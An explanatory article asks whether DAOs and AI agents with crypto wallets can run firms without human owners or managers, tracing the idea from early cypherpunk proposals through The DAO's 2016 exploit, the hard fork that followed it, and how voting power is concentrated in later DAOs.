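# Blockchain Autonomous Organizations and AI Agents with Crypto Wallets: Can a Firm Run Without Human Owners or Managers?

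## What would count as a firm without owners or managers?

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose treasury and voting rules sit in programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. The first to attract wide attention was The DAO, a venture fund that raised its money on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Since 2024, developers have also given cryptocurrency accounts to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. Some of these agents issue tokens, trade and pay for services. Promoters of both DAOs and AI agents have described them as firms that need no human owner or manager. The idea is older than either, and the people who first wrote it down disagreed about which humans such a firm should do without.

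### One payment, from signature to settlement

Every computer on a blockchain network, called a node, runs and records the same transactions. As the DAO Wiki explains, the network groups transactions into blocks and adds one block at a time, each with a mathematical proof that it follows from the block before. To change an old entry, someone would have to redo the later blocks and get the rest of the network to accept the result.

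Suppose a customer owes a file-storage service 20 dollars and pays in USDC, a stablecoin (a token whose price is pegged to a currency). Her software generates a private key, which is a very large random number, and uses it to calculate an address, which works like an account number. Nobody can feasibly calculate the key from the address. A wallet is an address together with its key, or with a program that can spend from the address. The ledger records how much belongs to each address, so the wallet itself contains no coins. Whoever has the key can spend the balance.

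Her software writes a message that moves 20 USDC from her address to the service's address, adds a serial number and a fee, and signs the message with the private key. The signature proves that the sender has the key without revealing it. Nodes check the signature, the serial number (so that nobody can submit the same payment twice) and whether she has enough money for the fee, then pass the message on. The node whose turn it is to propose the next block includes the payment. Every other node also runs the transaction, and if the results agree, the payment is on the ledger. It counts as settled once the network has confirmed enough later blocks that nobody could reverse it without enormous expense or the agreement of most participants.

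USDC is itself a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules when called. A token like this is essentially a table of addresses and balances. When the customer paid, the program subtracted 20 from one balance and added 20 to another. Some tokens, called governance tokens, also carry votes, which DAOs use to make decisions. USDC's dollar peg depends on a company outside the blockchain, Circle, which issues USDC, promises to redeem it for dollars, and can freeze the balance at any address. But no bank clerk approved the payment, and nodes check a signature the same way whether a person or a program produced it, so software can hold and spend money without a bank account in somebody's name.

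Smart contracts can do more than keep balances. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Buterin (2014) gave the example of a client who locks 500 dollars in a contract while a developer builds a website. If the client accepts the work, the contract releases the money. If the two disagree, a judge decides after seven days. The contract can hold the money and enforce the verdict, but it cannot tell a good website from a bad one. Oracles, the services that carry outside data to a blockchain, have the same limit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the multi-university Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), points out that an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it rained.

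A smart contract runs only when somebody sends it a transaction and pays the fee. Stopping one can be much harder than starting it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper on AI agents that outlive the people they worked for, notes that even a deployed contract's developers cannot recall it. This is true of immutable contracts, but many developers keep an upgrade key that lets its holder replace or pause the code. The DAO had no such remedy in 2016, and halting it took a hard fork, a contested change to the rules of the whole Ethereum network.

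### From rented servers to companies made of code

The cryptographer Adam Back (1998) proposed a market where self-funding programs would buy processor time, bandwidth and disk space. He described it in *autonomous agents*, a message sent to the Cypherpunks mailing list on 12 January. A program's profits could go to its creator or pay for its further spread. Back recognized that such a program could also pay for break-ins, and he asked his readers whether they would let one loose on their own machines. The proposal lacked a kind of money that a program could hold, which Bitcoin supplied in 2009.

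*StorJ*, by the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell and dated 6 December 2011, is the fullest early sketch. It describes a file-hosting program with no staff. (Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* credits the underlying idea to a forum user, julz, in the same discussion.) A customer sends enough bitcoin for a day's storage and one download, and then sends the file. The program deducts from this balance for each day of storage and each byte transferred. If the balance falls below zero, the program stops downloads and eventually deletes the file. It uses its revenue to rent another server and install a copy of itself there.

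Software of that time could not work out how to use an unfamiliar hosting company, so in Maxwell's design the program buys that knowledge from people. It publishes a call for proposals, and a human responds with a script for loading the program onto a new host and puts up the full cost of the new copy plus an extra sum. The parent program tests the copy, sends it customers (through the parent at first, to check the service they get) and takes a share of the profits. If the copy doesn't make money, or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the investor's money. If the copy succeeds, the investor gets the stake back with interest, and the copy takes control of its own server and funds. Maxwell also imagined such programs ordering their own incorporation through web forms.

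The design still involves many people: customers, investors, script writers and, above all, hosts. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, the server provider deletes the account, and the agent with it, when the balance runs out. A dishonest provider could also steal the wallet, so the wiki proposed sealing the private key in tamper-resistant hardware, an early form of the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that some agents now use. Garzik (2013) reposted Maxwell's sketch on 7 January in *StorJ, and Bitcoin autonomous agents*, calling it theoretically possible, and later added that the storage project named Storj is unrelated.

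Daniel Larimer, the programmer behind the BitShares blockchain, coined the name "decentralized autonomous corporation" (DAC) on 7 September 2013, according to a chronology that his father, Stan Larimer, later attached to an essay of his own. The essay, *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics* (Stan Larimer, 2013), appeared on 14 September and treated Bitcoin as an unmanned company. In its analogy, the coins are shares and the miners, whose computers add the blocks, are employees. Only the miners vote on the rules, by choosing which version of the software to run. Stan Larimer wanted to remove the corruptible humans, including the founders, because a government can always pressure a developer who still has control. Daniel Larimer wanted to remove courts as well. *The law of the free* (Daniel Larimer, 2013), a mailing-list message of 2 November, described a decentralized bank that would lend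 out its own notes against its own shares, with no contractual obligations to anyone.

In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (2013), Vitalik Buterin, later a founder of Ethereum, observed that two centuries of machinery had replaced workers at the bottom of the firm but not managers at the top. He asked whether code could carry out a company's mission statement, earning revenue and paying people for the jobs that still needed them. The essay first appeared in *Bitcoin Magazine*, and the copy on the Ethereum blog is dated 31 December. Stan Larimer's chronology dates the original to 19 September. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a scholarly history of the term by Hassan and De Filippi (2021), gives 13 September, which looks like a slip, since the time code in the web address it cites corresponds to the early hours of 20 September.

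Buterin pointed out that if a program runs on only one computer, that computer's owner can shut it down or rewrite it to send himself all the money. So the program must run on many computers at once, which raises the problem of where to keep the private key. Stan Larimer had concluded that a DAC with open code cannot keep a secret and therefore cannot have a wallet. To get around this, Buterin considered a multisig, a wallet that pays out only when a set number of key holders sign. This would work in principle with, say, 501 signatures from 1,000 machines. But at about 70 bytes each, the signatures alone came to 35 kilobytes, and Bitcoin software by default refused scripts above 10,000 bytes.

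Buterin's preferred answer was secure multiparty computation. The method splits a secret into N pieces so that any K of them, but no fewer, can recover it, and the machines calculate with the pieces without reassembling the secret. The work grows with the cube of the number of machines, from roughly 1,000 steps for ten machines to a billion for a thousand. He thought a thousand machines was about the practical limit, and would have run only the core of the company this way, leaving harder thinking to outside contractors.

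Ethereum later avoided this difficulty, at least for money. A smart contract has no private key. Its code determines when funds move, and every node checks that the code was followed. But the nodes do this by repeating the calculation in public, so a contract can't keep secrets, and running anything as computationally demanding as a large language model is impractical. *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (Buterin, 2013) lists two capacities for the corporation, thinking and holding capital. Smart contracts are good at holding capital but poor at thinking. An AI agent is better at thinking but worse at holding capital, because its model runs on somebody's server and its private key has to be stored somewhere too.

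By May 2014 Buterin was writing about organizations in general, not only corporations, and trying to clarify the terms for them. He defined a decentralized organization (DO) as an ordinary organization moved onto a blockchain, where people still make the decisions and code enforces them. In a DAO, the code makes the decisions and people do the tasks it cannot. He set this out as a grid, with decisions at the center and work at the edges.

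| | Humans at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation at the center** | DAO | Artificial intelligence |
| **Humans at the center** | Ordinary organization, DO | Robots, as on an assembly line |

Another dimension was internal capital, property that the organization can use to reward people. Without it, a DAO is only a decentralized application, such as the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Buterin borrowed Daniel Larimer's criterion that a corporation, or DAC, pays dividends. Larimer and Evans report in *Decentralized Autonomous Jedi Mind Tricks* that David Johnston, a developer of the Mastercoin project, preferred the term "distributed applications", partly because it did not call to mind regulated things like shares.

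Buterin's grid did not settle what counts as a DAO. Ethereum's white paper, as quoted by Hassan and De Filippi, defines a DAO as an entity whose members can spend its funds and modify its code, which in Buterin's grid would put humans at the center. Hassan and De Filippi found in 2021 that writers still disagreed about the word "autonomous". Some took it to mean that the organization runs without any human intervention, and others only that no small group can run it as they please. The first meaning excludes almost any DAO with active members, while the second is loose enough to include a well-run cooperative.

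### Four tests

In a corner shop, one person usually takes the profit, sets the prices and can close the shop for good, and the shop may well close when she retires. The words "owner" and "manager" combine these roles, but in software they can be separate. Four questions distinguish them: who has a claim on the profits (what remains after costs); who decides what the firm does, including what it charges and spends; who can stop or redirect it, with or without the right to; and what keeps it running after its makers leave. In a firm without owners, no person would have a claim on the profits, and in a firm without managers, no person would make the decisions. Someone might still be able to shut such a firm down, or it might run out of money within a month.

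A vending machine makes a sale without anyone deciding anything. In that narrow sense it has no manager, although somebody chose the prices and stock beforehand. It fails the other tests because its owner collects the cash, anyone who can reach the plug can stop it, and it soon runs out of stock if nobody refills it.

An ordinary company gives nearly the reverse result. In Buterin's example of a chain of stores, investors hold the shares, the authority to hire and fire comes from them, and customers come and go. People take the profit and make the decisions, and directors, shareholders or a court can wind the business up. Yet the company may outlast its founders, because its revenue pays for their replacements and the law lets it continue when its shareholders change. In a charity, no one has a claim on the surplus, but trustees and managers are in charge. So an organization can have managers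 without having owners, and it can outlast its founders while remaining under someone's control.

Buterin's example of an autonomous agent that already existed in 2014 was a computer virus, a single-purpose program that spreads without deliberate human help and that its author may be unable to call back. He left full autonomous agents, which could adapt to any change, to science fiction. Such a virus has no manager, but it is hardly a firm, because it has no capital and takes computing power without paying for it. StorJ, as Maxwell designed it, is closer to a firm. Once a copy has repaid its investor, no person has a claim on its earnings, its rules set its prices, and customers' fees pay for its server. It is weaker on the question of who can stop it, because any host can delete the copy on its own machines. Maxwell's defence was to have many copies with many hosts.

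Bitcoin is harder to stop than any one server, but people have redirected it. In 2013 a difference between two versions of its software split the ledger in two. The operators of the large mining pools conferred in a chat room and moved their computers to the branch that suited users of the older version, and within six hours the other branch had been abandoned. Buterin thought this made Bitcoin a DO for the occasion. By his definition, collusion among members is considered a bug in a DAO but the proper way to make decisions in a DO. His distinction concerns what a community regards as legitimate, but whether people can stop or redirect an organization depends on who is able to collude.

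### What a wallet gives an AI agent

Some lawyers took Bitcoin to mean that software could already own itself. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that a program could do business on its own account, with no financial tie to any existing person. Sellers of wallets for AI agents now make a similar claim, that an agent with a wallet is autonomous because it can earn, spend and survive by itself. Allen and colleagues list this claim among the field's misconceptions and trace it to two meanings of the word "autonomous".

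In AI research, an autonomous system acts on its own perception and learning, not just on fixed instructions. The IC3 survey calls this intelligence autonomy and acknowledges that current agents have a good deal of it. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous when nobody can tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Giving an agent a wallet provides neither kind of autonomy, because the model becomes no more capable and the server's administrator can still switch it off. The wallet only adds automation, allowing the agent to trade and pay without a person approving each transaction.

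An AI agent does not need a blockchain to buy things. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes products that let agents make purchases for consumers using existing payment networks and ordinary bank accounts.

Reasonable definitions can make it easy to confuse acting without human approval with being free of human control. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as software that runs on a language model, has lasting access to funds, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This sensibly distinguishes such agents from trading tools that wait for a click. But the definition doesn't cover who can shut the agent down, so a program can meet it even if its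 operator, the person or company that deployed it, can end it with one command.

Execution autonomy, then, concerns who can stop or redirect an agent. Automation only partly determines who decides, as with the vending machine, because the operator chose the agent's purpose and may later rewrite its instructions. Neither determines who gets the profits, which depends on how the developer sets up the wallets. The same software could run under any of the arrangements that *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes, in which copies of an agent keep all their revenue, draw on a common wallet that the developer started, or pay part of their surplus into one that the developer shares.

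In Allen and colleagues' account, blockchain payments still have one advantage. The network can process an agent's transaction on the same terms as a person's, and it is hard to censor. This matters to anyone who expects a bank or card company to refuse their business. The advantage is smaller for an agent that keeps its money in a stablecoin like USDC, because the issuer can freeze the balance.

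## What did the collapse of The DAO in 2016 show about who controls a company made of code?

The DAO was an investment fund meant to have owners but no managers. Its investors, who numbered more than 11,000 by late May 2016, would choose projects by vote, without a board or staff. Programmers at Slock.it, a German start-up, had written most of the code and kept no key that would let them change it later.

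### How the fund was meant to work

The token sale ran for 28 days from 30 April. Investors sent ether, Ethereum's currency, to the contract and received 100 DAO tokens per ether at the starting price. Christoph Jentzsch, the lead developer, had expected about five million dollars, according to Junion (2021), in *The DAO hack*, a history on Ethereum's website. The sale brought in about 12 million ether, then worth some 150 million dollars. This was around 15% of all the ether in existence, so The DAO's later troubles affected the whole Ethereum community. In mid-May the 100 largest holders had about 46% of the tokens, though none had as much as 4%.

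A contractor would post a proposal with a price. Volunteers called curators checked who the contractor was and whether the project was legal, and approved the address for payment. Token holders voted in proportion to their tokens. If holders of enough tokens voted (Junion gives the minimum as 20% of all tokens) and the vote was in favor, the contract sent the ether without anyone's signature. Any profits would go back to the contract for the holders. The curators could not spend the fund's money, but they could block a payment.

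Holders who disagreed with the majority could leave through a function called split. It moved their share of the ether into a new contract with the same code, a "child DAO", under a curator of their choice. The child DAO could not pay anything out for 27 days, and after that it could pay only through its own proposal, which took another two weeks. Someone who wanted a refund would split alone and then vote to pay themselves.

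In May, before any project had received money, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer called for a halt to approving proposals (*A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO*, 2016). They thought the voting rules favored spending. Holders who voted could not leave until the vote was over, which discouraged those who expected a proposal to lose money from voting against it. They also warned that an attacker could follow investors into a split and interfere with their exit. The fund collapsed because of a different flaw in the same split function.

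### A payment before the balance changed

The split function moved the holder's share of the ether to the child DAO, then paid the holder any reward from past investments, and only then set the holder's token balance to zero. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the theft to this order. An Ethereum account can be a contract, and a payment to a contract can run its code. When the attacker's contract received the reward payment, it called split again while the old balance was still on record.

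Suppose the fund has 1,000 ether and 100,000 tokens, and the attacker has 1,000 tokens. Her share is

1,000 tokens ÷ 100,000 tokens × 1,000 ether = 10 ether.

Her first call moves 10 ether into her child DAO and sends her contract a reward, which may be tiny. Receiving the reward triggers her contract to call the split function again. The record still shows 1,000 tokens in her name, so another 10 ether moves and another reward goes out, which triggers a third call. A technical limit stops the nested calls after about 30, when 300 ether has moved.

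The calls finish only then, and each one sets the attacker's balance to zero. That should have limited her to one round, but Daian found a way around it. Just before the calls finished, the attacker could send the tokens to a second account, so that the function zeroed an account that was already empty. She could then send the tokens back for the next round. The contract also kept using the fund's size from when the split began, so each call would still move 10 ether after most of the money had gone. In this example, three rounds take 900 of the 1,000 ether. Junion compares the flaw to a cash machine that lowers the customer's balance only after it has paid out.

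Developers already knew about this kind of bug. On 12 June, Stephan Tual of Slock.it announced that it put no DAO funds at risk, a claim that Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) later quoted against him. On 14 June, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) described the bug's discovery and reported repair as the first real test of how The DAO solved problems. But the repair existed only in a draft of the next version, and nobody could add it to the running contract. Daian found that the new version was also open to the same attack.

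By then the attacker had posted a split proposal titled "Lonely, so Lonely" and was waiting out the required week of debate. Nobody else joined the split. The drain began on 17 June and stopped some hours later, for reasons still unknown, after about 3.6 million ether, worth more than 50 million dollars, had moved.

### The rescue

The thief could not yet spend the money because it was in a child DAO, soon called the Dark DAO, where the 27-day lock also applied. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, told Bitcoin Magazine that the delay would give users, miners and developers time to decide what to do. Buterin could not freeze the funds himself. On the day of the theft, in *Critical Update Re: DAO Vulnerability*, Buterin (2016) asked investors to stay calm and miners to be ready to run new software that would freeze the funds, if they agreed with it.

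Some developers acted without waiting for the miners. Alex Van de Sande worked for the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind much of Ethereum's development, and was one of The DAO's curators. He and several others planned to use the same exploit to take the remaining ether before another thief did. A new split needed a week's debate, so they had to join one already under way. They missed the first because Van de Sande's internet connection failed half an hour before it closed. On 21 June other attackers began draining the fund. The group joined another split and got six million tokens from large holders so that each call would move more ether. They outpaced the attackers and took 7.2 million ether, though no vote of investors had authorized them to do so. "DAO is being securely drained. Do not panic," Van de Sande wrote on Twitter, as ForkLog reported.

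Miners then had to decide whether to freeze The DAO's funds through a soft fork, in which miners apply stricter rules than before. If most miners do so, the others must comply or have their blocks rejected. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) presented software on 24 June that would reject any transaction taking money out of The DAO or its child DAOs, apart from withdrawals by a few approved accounts. Miners would vote through a setting they already controlled, the limit on how much computation fits in a block. Supporters would lower it from 4.7 million units, called gas, toward 3.14 million. If the limit was at or below 4 million at block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, the freeze would begin. Miners who did not update their software counted as opposed. Investors had no vote. The freeze would also have blocked withdrawals by people who had split off honestly, until the developers released a correction.

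The plan failed within days. On 28 June, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and a co-author explained on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) that it would let anyone clog Ethereum almost for free. Normally the sender of a transaction pays for the computing it uses, even if it fails. Under the soft fork, a miner would have to run a transaction to learn whether it touched the Dark DAO, and if it did, discard it and collect no fee. An attacker could put a million steps of useless calculation before the step that touched the Dark DAO, and offer a very high fee so that miners would run the transaction first, knowing she would never have to pay it. Miners could not reliably screen out such transactions beforehand, because in general the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it.

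The Ethereum Foundation's *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016), published the same day, rated the weakness as high in both likelihood and severity and suggested that miners vote against the freeze. The developers dropped the freeze. A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the same weakness threatens any majority of miners that tries to exclude transactions based on what the transactions do. However, validators on some later blockchains have managed to freeze funds.

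Hacking Distributed estimated that doing nothing would have cost investors between 30% and 100% of their money. The alternative was a hard fork, which nodes could follow only by running new software. In *To fork or not to fork*, written for the Ethereum Foundation on 15 July, Wilcke (2016) said that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. But somebody had to choose the default setting in Geth, the foundation's widely used Ethereum software, and time was short. Wilcke announced that a poll of ether holders, with one vote per ether, would decide the default.

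The count came the next day. Holders of 4.5 million of the roughly 82 million ether in existence had voted, a turnout of 5.5%. They favored the fork by 87% to 13%. A quarter of the yes votes came from a single address, although the result would have been the same without it. The poll is weak evidence of what the community wanted, because people had hardly any notice and the yes votes amounted to less than 5% of all ether. But it made the fork the default, so anyone who updated Geth and wanted to stay on the old chain had to add a setting called "oppose-dao-fork".

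Mining pools, which combine the computers of many miners, also had to choose. One operator polled the miners in two of its pools, weighting votes by computing power. At ethermine, where the vote was larger, 75% of the vote was for the fork. At ethpool, 65% was against it, though some members suspected that someone had rented machines to swing the result. The operator moved ethpool to the new chain anyway, because the other large pools were going there and blocks on the losing chain might be worthless.

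On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs, including the Dark DAO and the rescuers' contract, to a refund contract. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners were on the new chain. Holders could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether, and had already withdrawn 4.5 million ether.

According to *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the technical record of the fork, Ethereum's software took the balances of a list of accounts and assigned them to another account, without a signature from anyone who controlled them. The earlier transactions stayed on the ledger and Ethereum's general rules did not change, so the fork did not wind Ethereum back to before the theft, although accounts often describe it that way. A blockchain is supposed to prevent transfers without a signature, but this one worked because most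 of the people running the network installed the software that carried it out.

Some refused the fork and continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who owned ether before the fork now had the same amount on each chain. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) wrote that the foundation would put its resources into the new chain but did not oppose the other. The original code still applied on Ethereum Classic, so the thief kept about 3.6 million coins there. The rescuers also had coins on that chain, and in August they sent 2.9 million to the exchange Poloniex to sell for ether. Poloniex froze 86% of them and later gave them back, and the group set up a refund contract on the old chain. Even with the original code intact, the company running an exchange could freeze coins deposited there.

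### Did people overrule the code?

"Code is law" is the view that anything a smart contract permits is allowed, even if its programmers did not intend it. The day after the theft, someone claiming to be the attacker thanked The DAO for a "reward" of 3,641,694 ether, in a letter that Fortune (2016) quoted. The letter described the repeated payments as a feature of the code. Its digital signature was invalid, so anyone could have written it, but the argument does not depend on who did. The DAO's website had promised an organization run by "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", a phrase Gerard used as a subtitle in *The DAO*. If investors agreed to be bound by the code alone, they had also agreed to the payments its bug allowed.

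On this reading, the fork showed that the promise was false, because people overruled the code as soon as enough important people disliked the result. Gerard's answer to whether such an organization can work without human intervention was "no, probably not". *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) says that the fork was a quick emergency intervention by a fairly small group with technical and economic influence, and that miners, exchanges, developers and users then ratified it by adopting it. Events support this description, since Foundation developers wrote the options and chose the poll that set the default, and the operator of ethpool went against most of the pool's miners who voted because of what other operators were doing.

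Supporters of the fork replied that humans should have the final say, and that a thief should not profit from a programming error. They could also point out that the fork had needed wide agreement, because nobody could compel a miner, an exchange or a user to install the new software. A bank, by contrast, can reverse a transfer on its own authority, and a company's directors can sell a division over the objections of a minority. Those who objected to the fork kept a working chain with all their coins on it. Junion, writing in 2021, found no similar bailout on Ethereum in the five years after the fork.

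Dissenters could stay on the old chain, Ethereum Classic, but it was smaller and less secure. The foundation applied the Ethereum name to the forked chain, where most developers and users went. With far fewer miners, the old chain cost less to attack. In 2019 and 2020, attackers who gathered a majority of its computing power spent the same coins twice, stealing several million dollars' worth. Ethereum Classic was still running in November 2026, with about 500 nodes.

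Such forks are rare, and The DAO was an exception because its failure threatened the network it ran on. It had around 15% of all ether, and the price of ether had fallen by more than 35%. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) points out that Ethereum also planned to replace mining with a system in which participants' influence depends on how much ether they own, and the thief had nearly 5% of the supply. So people with no money in The DAO still had reasons to want the theft undone. Investors in a smaller contract could not have counted on that, so "unstoppable" was a fair description of what users of most Ethereum programs could expect.

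### What the token holders controlled

The people who stopped The DAO acted as miners, developers and owners of ether. DAO token holders did not vote in that capacity at any of these steps, although the money was theirs. A year later, their lack of control became a legal question.

On 25 July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2017), or SEC, announced that its investigation had found DAO tokens to be securities, like shares. It warned that selling tokens on a blockchain does not exempt an organization from securities law. American law treats an arrangement as an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the managerial efforts of others. The DAO's supporters could argue that it did not meet this test because the investors themselves made the decisions.

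The SEC rejected this. Holders could vote only on proposals approved by the curators, whom Slock.it had chosen, so the SEC regarded the vote as largely a formality. The holders were also numerous, scattered and mostly known only by their addresses, which made it hard for them to organize. They relied on Slock.it's founders to build and promote the fund, and the founders stepped in when the theft happened. The SEC brought no charges, so no court tested its reasoning. The SEC may have underrated the holders' power, because the curators could not spend anything without their votes. But the power to refuse a payment is much less than the power to run a fund, and the holders had not even been able to fix a known bug in time.

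A few named people still control a small part of the money. About 75,000 ether from the rescue did not fit the refund formula and stayed unclaimed. Much of it was the extra that late buyers had paid for their tokens. According to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*, anything left after January 2017 had been promised to smart contract security work in a 2016 blog post, but almost everyone forgot this until a researcher came across the post. By January 2026 the ether was worth more than $220 million. Griff Green, a former Slock.it employee and one of the rescuers, told Unchained (2026) that the curators had never touched it.

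Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) reports that six volunteers had looked after the keys informally for years. A board of seven, including Green, Buterin and Van de Sande, now oversees the fund, which plans to lend most of the ether to the network's security system for about eight million dollars a year and spend that income on security grants. Ethereum users will vote on some of the grants, and the original investors can still claim their money.

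## Who has run DAOs since then?

Many of the largest DAOs founded since 2016 manage protocols, which are sets of smart contracts that offer a service such as lending or currency exchange. Unlike The DAO, they usually keep some way to change their code. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, puts the combined treasuries of all DAOs at about 21.5 billion dollars in May 2023. Token holders can vote on matters from loan terms to staff budgets, but a few delegates, paid specialists and founders usually have most of the influence.

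### One proposal, from forum to execution

Aave is a lending protocol where people borrow tokens by pledging other tokens as collateral. In November 2026 its DAO considered a plan to let bitcoin owners borrow stablecoins while keeping their bitcoin on Bitcoin's own network, in vaults designed by Babylon Labs.

Such a plan begins as a post on a public forum, where specialists work out the terms. LlamaRisk, a risk analysis firm, suggested a limit of 300 bitcoin and a collateral factor of 78%, according to EconoTimes' *Aave V4 Bitcoin Borrowing Plan Faces DAO Vote Before Launch* (2026). At that factor, $100 of bitcoin would support a loan of up to $78.

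From 6 to 9 November, Aave token holders voted on a plan to accept native Bitcoin as collateral. They used Snapshot, a website where holders sign votes with their private keys and pay no fee, because the votes are not blockchain transactions. EconoTimes' *Aave Voters Advance Native Bitcoin Collateral Plan Toward Onchain Vote* (2026) noted that Babylon Labs reported 100% support. A Snapshot result cannot change a contract, so the plan still needed a binding vote on the blockchain.

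For that vote, someone writes the change as exact instructions to the protocol's contracts. A governance contract counts the votes and checks that they reach the quorum, the minimum needed for a valid result. If the proposal passes, it typically waits a day or more so that people can inspect the code and users who object can withdraw their money. Someone then sends the transaction that carries it out, and people can intervene at each of these stages.

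| Stage | Who can step in |
|---|---|
| Forum post | The founding company, risk firms and delegates shape the terms |
| Snapshot vote | Large holders and delegates can end the plan |
| On-chain vote | Only holders with enough votes may submit a proposal, and delegates often decide it |
| Time delay | In some DAOs a security council (a small group with emergency powers) or the founding team can cancel it |
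| Execution | Where the code cannot act alone, multisig signers move the money, and a foundation or company signs contracts and hires staff |

Some DAOs elect a council to make decisions for them. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO each elect seven members for six months. But *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that the election takes place off the blockchain, so the outgoing members have to hand over control of the multisig themselves.

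The people who write proposals also have power. In the same month, LlamaRisk proposed freezing three tokens on an older version of Aave, which would affect $538.6 million of collateral. EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) reports that a forum post signed as the founder of StakeWise, which issues one of the tokens, asked for a separate vote on that token. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that the proposal author's own choice and the order of the options were associated with how people voted. This doesn't prove that proposal authors sway voters, since they may propose what voters already want.

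### Who votes

Born and colleagues recorded the 100 largest addresses for four governance tokens in late 2022 and in May 2023, then searched public labels, forums and social media to identify the owners. The distribution hardly changed between the two dates. These are the figures for May 2023.

| Protocol | Addresses holding the token | Share of top 5 | Share of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 160,973 | 48% | 83% |
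| Ampleforth | 26,271 | 59% | 93% |
| MakerDAO | 94,766 | 38% | 84% |
| Uniswap | 369,611 | 46% | 85% |

The table gives only a rough idea of who could win a vote, because an address is not the same as a person. Addresses linked to Uniswap itself, which may belong to its treasury or developers, held 43% of its tokens in October 2022. Exchanges hold tokens for thousands of customers.

Pahari and colleagues measured voting power more directly. They chose 48 active DAOs on Ethereum with the largest treasuries, read their contracts and took balances from the blockchain as of 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. Thirty-six required holders to register tokens before voting, and on average holders had registered only 21% of eligible tokens. In 14 of those 36, exchanges and lending protocols held more tokens than holders had registered.

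Customers who leave tokens on an exchange generally cannot vote with them, and other holders object if the exchange votes with them instead. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap's DAO in 2022, but withdrew after an outcry and called the registration a mistake.

Turnout is usually low, though studies measure it differently. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, gives an average of 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in companies. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found turnout of about 64% of voting power among DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain. Only locked tokens carry votes there, voting earns rewards, and holders can set their votes to follow someone else's automatically. The result suggests that design can raise turnout, but it doesn't show that holders studied the proposals.

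Most DAOs also let holders delegate their votes to someone else while keeping their tokens. Born and colleagues found that the top voters across the four protocols were mostly delegates, many of whom could not be identified from public records. Uniswap's top voter was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, with votes from 125 delegators in May 2023. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) examined Uniswap's votes from September 2020 to April 2022 and found that the largest voter cast 46% of the votes on average, although concentration gradually declined.

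Delegation lets inactive holders be represented in votes, but *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) argues that it often makes voting power more unequal. Pahari and colleagues found mixed evidence. In a fifth of the DAOs they studied, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes was at least five percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. In about 40% of the DAOs that allowed delegation, the difference was negligible.

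Insiders have other advantages. *Slaying the Dragon* cites a study of 872 DAOs. In 7.54% of them, developers, administrators and other contributors had enough votes, on average, to decide matters alone. Another study it cites found that people managing proposals earned 9.5% more than the market by trading on what they knew.

### The comparison with shareholders

Most shareholders leave the running of their companies to directors and let fund managers or other proxies vote for them, so a DAO in which a few delegates decide most questions has not necessarily failed. DAO members can also take back the votes they have delegated at any time, and anyone can inspect the ballots on the blockchain. Despite their concentrated votes, DAOs have kept lending and exchange protocols worth billions of dollars running for years.

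Born and colleagues accept much of the comparison. They describe turnout as low in both DAOs and companies, which conflicts with the 70–80% company turnout reported in *Slaying the Dragon*. But company directors have legal duties, while the delegates who in effect manage many DAOs generally have no comparable duty to the people whose votes they cast. Shareholders also receive documents before an annual meeting, whereas DAO proposals appear all year and some of the discussion takes place in private chat groups.

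### Buying a treasury

If each token carries a vote, anyone with enough money can buy control. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens priced at $1 each and a treasury of $400,000. If holders of 5% of the tokens usually vote, a buyer with 50,001 tokens can outvote them and send herself the treasury. If her buying doesn't raise the price, she spends about $50,000 and gains about $350,000, even if her tokens become worthless. The attack is profitable whenever the treasury is worth more than the tokens needed to win the vote.

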